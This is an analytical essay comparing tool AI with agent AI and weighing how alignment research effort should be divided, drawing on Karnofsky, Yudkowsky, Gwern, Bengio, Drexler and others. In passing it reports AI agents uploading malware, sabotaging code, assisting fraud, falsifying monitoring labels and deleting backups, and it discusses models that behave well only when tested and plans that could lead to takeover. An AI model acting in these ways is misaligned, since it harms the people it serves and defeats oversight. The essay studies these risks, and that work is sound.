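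*Tools versus agents* illustrates the attraction of tools with an AI that is asked to "prevent human suffering" and comes up with two plans, killing everyone or curing all diseases. An agent might carry out the first plan, while a tool would show both to people, who would obviously choose the second.

### Can people check the advice?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, replied that leaving out the last step removes less of the danger than it seems to. A tool that planned better than people would still need a model of the world and of what its user wants, and a way to search for plans. A mistake in any of these could produce a disastrous plan, and the user would have to notice it. But if you ask a chess computer why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If an AI proposed a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, nobody could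 confirm that the protein would work by reading the sequence.

Scientists could still test the protein on cells before giving it to a patient, and a tool leaves them time to do so. But many plans can't be tested first, so the user may have only the AI's summary, which could leave out an important drawback.

Yudkowsky summed up this outlook as "Most math kills you" in the comments on Karnofsky's original essay, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. But he didn't completely deny that a tool would be safer than an agent, so he and Karnofsky disagreed mainly about how much safer it would be.

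In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried that the search for plans could itself be dangerous, because a powerful search can find solutions its designers never considered. He describes an experiment in which a program meant to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, instead evolved a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. A much more capable search might discover that acquiring resources or misleading its user would help it find an answer. Bostrom suggested that it may be safer to design an agent deliberately than to let agent-like behaviour emerge from a search that nobody thinks of as an agent.

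### Would tools stay tools?

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that even a safe tool would lose out to agents. For example, people would rather be driven to their destination than be given good directions.

Human checking also takes up a larger share of the total time as AI improves. Suppose an AI takes ten minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes another ten to check it. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, the process still takes just over ten minutes, but without the person it would take six seconds. The person may eventually make the results worse, too. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, human judgement used to add a lot. According to Gwern, from about 2007 victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

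Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose an AI has to find a material's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. It would need a thousand or more tests at random temperatures. If it can choose each temperature, it can halve the range every time and finish in ten tests. Karnofsky's tool would work from a fixed set of data and could only recommend collecting more.

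The argument about learning is weaker than the one about cost. Gwern's examples include AlphaGo, a program that became superhuman at the board game Go by playing against itself, and networks that choose which part of an image to examine. Their actions take place only inside a game or a calculation. A developer can let a system explore freely in training and then release a version that just answers questions.

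In reply to the claim that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals, Karnofsky said that anyone that reckless would also ignore theories of safe goals, so the remedy is security measures to stop them. But tools can also become agents gradually, without anyone being reckless. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's essay described writing programs that answer a question and then, once they do so reliably, letting them act with as little human input as possible.

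Language models have since followed much the same path. The early chatbots only answered questions, which supports Karnofsky's view that general AI could be a tool. Developers then moved towards agents, as Gwern's argument predicts. They connected the models to email, databases and the web. By 2025 the leading companies were focusing on general-purpose agents, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025).

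### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed comprehensive AI services, in which many systems with bounded tasks, including the task of building new services, together do everything one general agent could do. A translation service might contain a great deal of knowledge about history, chemistry and human psychology, but its task ends when it has translated the text.

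Some of these services would be agents. Drexler expects people to hand over decisions that need a fast response, such as controlling a vehicle, because computers react faster. A robotaxi decides when to brake, but the passenger still chooses the destination. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and allow more time, so leaders can ask an AI for excellent options and still choose among them.

Drexler admits that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and that a group of connected services might start behaving like an agent without anyone intending it. His forecast that general agents would offer no compelling value looks doubtful so far, because companies have found it convenient to use one model for many tasks. This doesn't show, however, that bounded services would be less safe.

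### The recent proposals

Bengio and colleagues say that an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, goals, and the ability to affect the world. They propose a "Scientist AI" that has no goals and can affect the world only through its answers. One part generates theories that could explain the available data. Another answers questions by averaging over those theories, giving more weight to simple ones that fit the data well. If theories with 99% of the weight imply that an action is harmless and the rest imply that it would kill someone, the system would report a 1% chance of death instead of relying only on the most likely theory.

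Such a system could act as a runtime monitor, checking an agent's actions and blocking any whose chance of harm is too high. But engineers could not verify it like the simple monitor in Simplex, because Bengio and colleagues require it to be at least as capable as the agent it guards. They also acknowledge that researchers have tried the underlying methods only on small problems. A user could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers.

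The physicist Max Tegmark favours tools because he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive before anyone knows how to control it (*The Hopium Wars*, 2024). AGI here means AI that can do virtually everything people can. According to Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI* (2024), he told a conference in Lisbon that AGI is "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable" and that tool AI can deliver an inspiring future without it. He is president of the Future of Life Institute, which has publicized his call for governments and industry to build such tools.

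In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) turns this position into a legal proposal. He argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that their developers should face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if nobody was careless. A system that lacks one of the three properties could escape this extra liability. His example is a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow. He doesn't claim that every tool is safe, and compares the difference between tools and these systems to that between a chainsaw and a pet tiger.

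Aguirre's definition of "tool" is therefore much broader than Karnofsky's. It includes systems that act on their own, provided they are limited enough for people to control. Under Karnofsky's definition and the one used here, a self-driving car is an agent, though one that can do only one kind of task.

### A narrow safeguard is usually not a tool

People who favour simple safeguards need not favour tools over agents, because a simple safeguard can act on its own. Automatic braking, for example, applies the brakes without waiting for the driver to decide. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2012, when he noted that a car applies stability control without needing the driver's permission. Conversely, a language model that only answers questions is extremely general but leaves every action to its user.

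| | Advises a person | Acts on its own |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of harm | Lane departure warning, drug alert | Automatic braking, insulin pump that suspends delivery |
| One whole task | Diagnostic AI | Driverless car |
| Many tasks | Chatbot | AI agent with access to email and files |

How much a system does is therefore a separate choice from whether it acts. Comparing systems in the same row of the table may be a fairer way to test the two sides' predictions.

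### What driving, medicine and security add

In the top row, systems that act mostly do better than systems that advise. Lane keeping had better results than lane departure warnings alone, though chance could explain the difference, and the insulin pump reduced low glucose without anyone having to respond to an alert.

The exception is the warfarin alert, which was so hard to override that it delayed some patients' treatment. Pausing insulin for a few minutes does little harm if the pump is wrong, whereas withholding a drug can be dangerous. Automatic action therefore seems best where mistakes do little harm or where the system has the information it needs to avoid them.

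For the whole task of driving, partial automation with a supervising human showed no clear benefit, while Waymo's driverless cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This is the opposite of what we would expect if keeping a human in the loop made a system safer. But Waymo's cars also have better sensors, detailed maps and more capable software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the human. Partial automation also isn't a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because the car acts and the human only watches, so the result is better evidence against relying on a bored supervisor than against asking an AI for advice.

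Studies in medicine test advice more directly. Clinicians at Penda's clinics often followed sound advice only partly or not at all. In the study of health workers in Kano, Nigeria, about 53 of every 100 AI suggestions would have improved the care plan and 35 would have made it worse. Health workers followed about 20 of the helpful ones and 12 of the harmful ones, a net gain of 8. If every suggestion had gone straight into the plan, the net gain would have been 18.

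This calculation treats every change as equally important. If a bad change does more than about 1.45 times as much harm as a good one does good, it is better to let the health worker decide. Above about 1.65 times, ignoring the AI is better still. A human check this weak is therefore the best arrangement only in the narrow range between these two ratios. A physician who could tell good suggestions from bad would be much more useful, but the clinics that most need AI advice often don't have one.

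The best evidence for AI tools comes from computer security. People are a bottleneck there too, since maintainers have fixed only a small share of the flaws that AI has found, but agents have also done real damage. When Claude Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package, nobody was reviewing each action before the model took it. A reviewer who saw a proposal to upload malware to a public website would have had a good chance of stopping it, particularly if they knew the website was real.

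These results count against the general rule that a human in the loop is safer, but they don't support letting AI act freely. Waymo's cars do one task in areas the company has mapped, and an insulin controller adjusts one drug. Both fit Drexler's model of bounded services. Aguirre would exempt the car from his strictest rules, and Bengio and colleagues accept that narrow agents such as self-driving cars might operate safely. No agent that works across many tasks has a comparable record, and in the cybersecurity tests the boundary meant to limit the agents failed.

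### Why a car is a limited guide

A driverless car is trained to drive well. It gains nothing by deceiving its makers, and it cannot negotiate with engineers or hide a crash from them. A general-purpose model learns from human writing, which contains a lot of deception, and its training rewards answers that graders like. It can also often recognize when it is being tested. An agent that behaved well only when it expected to be checked could build an excellent record before anyone discovered the problem.

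Crashes are also visible and usually local. One car's error can injure people nearby, but the company has to report the crash and can then correct the software. A faulty update could affect a whole fleet at once, but the company could still take its cars off the road. An AI agent can copy files or give instructions to other systems in seconds. If it makes a subtle mistake in a company's accounts or introduces a flaw into software that thousands of firms use, nobody may notice for months.

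Driving also has an unusually clear measure of success, because everyone agrees that a collision is bad. People often disagree about whether an agent has managed a business or advised a government well, and it may take years to find out. A good driving record is therefore weak evidence that the same methods would produce a trustworthy general agent.

### The argument from catastrophe

Bengio and colleagues, Tegmark, and Aguirre mainly worry about losing control of AI altogether, so the best reply to all this evidence is that the case for tools never depended on their causing less harm on average. Bengio and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which people should not experiment in potentially catastrophic ways while the probability of disaster is unknown.

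Suppose general agents would save 1,000 more lives a year than tools, but might also cause a catastrophe that kills 100 million people. If the risk of that catastrophe were above 1 in 100,000 a year, the agents would do more harm than good on average. By the rule of three, it would take 300,000 years without a catastrophe to show from observation alone that the risk was lower. Even a perfect record in hospitals and on roads would hardly affect this calculation.

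Although the numbers are invented, the reasoning is sound, and it means the driving and medical data do little to weaken the case for tools. It does not show that tools are safe enough, because that requires people to be able to reject a catastrophic plan, and they have a poor record of checking AI advice. However, most of that record comes from busy people making routine decisions. A government deciding whether to follow an AI's economic strategy could take months and consult rival AI systems, so human review should be more reliable there than in a busy clinic.

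It would help less if the danger were spread over many steps, because each step could look harmless to the person who approved it. One commenter on Karnofsky's essay imagined people following a big, complicated plan they didn't really understand, and unknowingly helping the AI take over the world.

Catastrophe also doesn't require an AI agent. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could use their Scientist AI to design a biological weapon, and they want a second copy of the system to block dangerous answers. Bostrom thought that an AI that only answered questions could still give its operator enormous power. The human control that protects people from an AI with bad goals doesn't protect them from a malicious operator.

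## How should alignment research effort be divided?

Seat belts have saved far more American lives than automatic braking, but a safety engineer starting work today could well save more lives by improving automatic braking, because nearly every car already has belts. The engineer needs to consider marginal benefit, the harm averted by each added unit of effort. A funder with another $10 million for alignment research needs to do the same, and the record of narrow safeguards and learned systems shows only what past work achieved.

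### A model with two layers

Suppose an AI model's training prevents a fraction e1 of some harm, and a safeguard around the model prevents a fraction e2 of what gets through. If the two layers fail independently,

remaining harm = baseline × (1 − e1) × (1 − e2)

With a baseline of 100, e1 = 0.9 and e2 = 0.5, the remaining harm is 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5. Raising either e1 to 0.95 or e2 to 0.75 reduces it to 2.5. Halving either layer's failures halves the harm, so effort should go to the layer whose failures take less work to halve, regardless of which layer has prevented more harm so far.

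An improvement of one percentage point prevents more harm in the stronger layer. Raising e1 from 90% to 91% prevents 0.5 units of harm, while raising e2 from 50% to 51% prevents 0.1, because only a tenth of the harm reaches the safeguard. But a point is usually harder to gain at 90% than at 50%.

Now suppose that 4 of the 100 cases defeat both layers, much like the shared mistakes in Littlewood and Rushby's formula. The model still lets 10 cases through (those 4 and 6 others), and the safeguard would still miss 50 of the 100 (the same 4 and 46 others). If failures on the other 96 cases are independent, about 2.9 of those cases also get past both layers, so 6.9 units of harm remain instead of 5. Even if one layer were perfect on the other 96 cases, 4 units would remain.

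Effort should therefore go to the failures that the safeguard and the model share, if researchers can find them. Improving the safeguard to stop two of these cases prevents 2 units of harm, while improving it to stop two more of the other cases prevents only about 0.1, because the model already stops 15 out of 16 of those.

### Which failures do alignment methods share?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, tried to find out. They took seven methods for making AI safe and judged whether each would fail under seven conditions. Three of the methods are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models. They are training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. In Dung and Mai's judgement, all three could fail if

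- AI abilities jump suddenly or go far beyond human level
- models learn to fake good behaviour early in training
- training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly
- judging a piece of work is about as hard as doing it
- good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

Using all three together would therefore add much less protection than it seems to. Two other methods, debate and representation engineering, have weaknesses that overlap less. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds the patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and changes them. Only the last condition threatens both methods, though debate may be expensive and nobody has shown that it works in a leading model. Because the last condition threatens six of the seven methods,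 Dung and Mai consider it one of the most pressing research problems.

They also argue that a less reliable method with unusual weaknesses is often a better investment than a more reliable one with common weaknesses. In the two-layer example, adding a third layer that stops half of the shared cases and half of the others would cut the remaining harm from 6.9 to 3.4. A layer that stops 90% of the other cases but none of the shared ones would cut it only to 4.3.

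Dung and Mai's analysis is exploratory, and its entries are judgements rather than measurements. In one case, their discussion lists deception and collusion as risks for a method, but their table lists neither as a risk for it. They also left out monitoring and safety testing, which may be the most useful additions because they work so differently from training.

### Where the effort goes now

No count covers the whole field, and the available counts are inconsistent. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that organisations working on technical AI safety had the equivalent of 604 full-time staff. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts $763.6 million in grants up to June 2026.

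| Research area | Technical staff, 2025 | Grants until June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained network) | 122 | $1 million |
| Evaluations (testing what models can and will do) | 100 | $97 million |
| Provably safe AI | 1 | $74 million |

Staff counts and grant totals are both inaccurate measures of how alignment research effort is divided. Interpretability has the most staff of any named speciality and provably safe AI has almost no staff, yet provably safe AI has over 70 times as much grant money as interpretability.

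The staff count puts each organisation in a single category, so all 40 people it lists at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers. It labels 190 people at other organisations "miscellaneous". The only person it lists under provably safe AI works at ARIA, which mainly funds teams at other institutions. The figures are informed guesses based on staff pages, LinkedIn and published work. One reader argued, based on past revisions, that the true total could be 50% to 100% higher.

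The grants total leaves out what AI companies spend on their own research. It also leaves out venture capital, including $50 million that investors put into Goodfire, an interpretability company. It does include some announced government budgets that have not been fully spent. The $74 million is the entire budget of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, converted from pounds.

Paper counts are also hard to interpret. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found 657 preprints on interpretability in 2025 and 1,777 on training models from human preferences. It used keyword searches, which can overlap and pick up unrelated work. Preference training has grown largely because it became standard commercial practice. Companies would presumably do much of that work without any safety funding, so an extra safety researcher probably adds less there than one might expect from the number of papers.

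The total effort available to divide is small. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) puts safety teams at under 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies, and under 1% at one of them. The UK AI Security Institute says that the Alignment Project, an international grant programme it set up, has £27 million for alignment research and has announced its first 60 grants.

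### What experts would fund next

In *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues came closest to measuring marginal benefit. They asked experts how far an extra $10 million over two years would advance each of 105 research areas, and how much solving each area's main problems would reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in damage. They then multiplied each area's two average scores.

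Forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow ranked first in O'Brien and colleagues' list of research areas. Six of the top ten areas involved better tests for dangerous abilities, and monitoring AI agents came fourth. Several kinds of computer security scored high on importance but low on what $10 million could achieve. Access control, for example, got 4.75 out of 5 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. These security measures are some of the most checkable safeguards on the list, and O'Brien and colleagues think they need larger programmes that run for several years.

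The ranking is only a rough guide. Of the 515 people invited, 53 took part, and only three of them rated the importance of the top area. Respondents rated areas they knew well, which may have led them to favour their own work. The survey closed in March 2025, well before AI agents had written proofs for Signal's code. A test for dangerous abilities also prevents harm only if somebody acts on the result, and thousands of software flaws found by AI remain unfixed for the same reason.

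### Three views on priorities

Some researchers, such as Tegmark and Omohundro, would put mathematical guarantees first. Nora Ammann, who now directs the Safeguarded AI programme, makes a more practical case in *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann argues that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, while people's ability to check it has not kept pace. If the AI also has to supply a proof, people can use its work without trusting the AI, even in situations no test covered.

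Apart from the risk of a wrong specification, the main objection is that a guarantee may go unused. Dung and Mai note that a provably safe system may perform so much worse than its rivals that nobody adopts it. Ammann reports that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

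David Dalrymple, who designed the programme, has also become more hopeful about ordinary training. He calls himself "the most formal-verification of the formal-verification guys", according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. But Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. He thinks current models are better aligned than he had expected. If he is right, adding proofs as a second layer of safety would prevent less harm, even though the proofs would be just as sound.

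Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, goes further. He left his job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thinks current strategies will be enough. On this view, the priority is to keep improving how companies train models' values and judgement. Models learn a lot about human values from their training text, so they can apply those values in situations nobody thought to write a rule for. For example, better judgement might have stopped the AI agent that deleted a company's only usable backups without breaking any rule.

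Garriga-Alonso also thinks developers can recover from many failures and learn from them. He expects progress to stay smooth enough that no new model gets a decisive advantage over everyone else. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, agrees that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve.

But Leike also says that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because models aren't really superhuman yet. Good behaviour may not carry over when they are. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave Reed (2026) an example of good behaviour not carrying over to a new task. His team at Google DeepMind had trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying anything racist, and it did so fairly well. When they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems.

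A model can also understand human values without acting on them. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* puts the chance that learning to predict text produces a misaligned model at only 1–5%. It argues that later training on long tasks is a greater concern, because gaining resources or power could help a model succeed at them. Current models still do things even when they can presumably predict that people would object. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes case studies from July 2026 in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI.

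Irving favours a portfolio of approaches. AI companies already combine training a model's character, using AI to help supervise AI, and monitoring. He thinks this combination could work but that nobody has a strong argument that it will, so his new non-profit, Resolution, is backing several neglected approaches. A portfolio is appealing because nobody has to know in advance which method will fail. If their failures were independent, ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together only once in 10 billion cases.

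If all ten fail in the same cases, however, the chance that they all fail together is still 10%. This is the main weakness of the portfolio view, and Dung and Mai's analysis suggests it is serious for the methods companies find easiest to use. Ten projects with different names may give a funder much less protection than three that fail for different reasons.

Irving also applies marginal reasoning to careers. Because so many safety researchers already work at AI companies, he thinks many of them would do more good in government or at a non-profit. He adds that it would probably be bad if they all left, but each researcher is only deciding for themselves. Irving is recruiting for such a non-profit, though his argument doesn't depend on that.

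### What would change the answer

The right division of effort depends largely on whether anyone can specify the harm. Where a program can check the requirement, as it can for a test machine's internet connection, building that check is often the best place to start, but once it runs before every test, another researcher can add little to it. Preventing manipulation depends much more on training and judgement, and that work has no obvious end point.

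Hard limits are more valuable against an adversary who adapts. Someone who keeps trying will probably get past a filter that occasionally errs, but they can't exceed a cap on total refunds. A model that hides its aims would also be an adversary, so anyone who doubts that training will produce good values has more reason to favor hard limits.

Garriga-Alonso and Irving disagree most about whether failures will give enough warning. Irving points out that developers who accidentally train a weak model notice and try again, whereas a serious enough alignment failure may be irreversible. Companies have strong commercial reasons to fix visible, recoverable failures, so an extra safety researcher may add little to that work. Failures that come without warning need more outside effort, because nobody can learn from them by trial and error.

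Finally, research has to finish before dangerous systems arrive. Irving expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years but accepts that it could take 10 to 20. Suppose one project would avert 10 units of harm but takes five years, and another would avert 4 but takes one year. If there is a 70% chance that dangerous systems arrive within five years and a 10% chance that they arrive within one, the expected benefits are 3 and 3.6, so the smaller project is better. If the chance of arrival within five years were 40%, the larger project would be better, with an expected benefit of 6. Short timelines therefore favour improving methods that companies already use over the long security programmes that O'Brien and colleagues recommend, unless those programmes can produce something useful early.

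### When AI does much of the research

AI is likely to reduce the effort needed for research most where results can be checked. Irving expects theoretical work to be unusually easy to automate because models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples, run numerical experiments and verify proofs. A proof checker also provides a good training signal. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that a checker that requires correctness in every case would be much harder for a model to cheat than tests that cover only some cases.

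Lower costs are a reason to do more of this work. In the two-layer model, if halving the safeguard's failures becomes ten times cheaper and nothing else changes, that improvement should come first. But lower costs don't necessarily mean that more people should work on proofs, because paying a team to produce something that will soon exist without them has little marginal benefit. When ARIA dropped its £18 million plan for specialised AI, Dalrymple expected general-purpose models to gain most of the same abilities anyway.

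People are then needed most for the work that AI has not sped up. Suppose a project takes nine person-years of writing proofs and one of specifying what to prove. If AI cuts the labour of writing proofs by a factor of 100, the total falls from 10 person-years to about 1.1, and more than 90% of what remains is specification. Ammann, like Tolmach and Klaus, expects this shift towards specifications. Some of the tools that ARIA now funds with the £18 million are meant to help people examine specifications.

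AI may help less with research that nobody can check mechanically, such as judging whether a training method will still work on a much more capable model. Irving's greatest uncertainty about timing is whether models will remain much worse at such "fuzzy" tasks than at tasks with verifiable answers. A misaligned model might also deliberately do poor alignment research, and in June 2026 Anthropic described a framework for testing defences against this. A proof checker would reject a bad proof whatever the model's motives, but readers could accept a bad argument about how models generalise. Finding reliable ways to judge that kind of work is therefore a good use of extra effort, particularly since many alignment methods depend on how models generalise.
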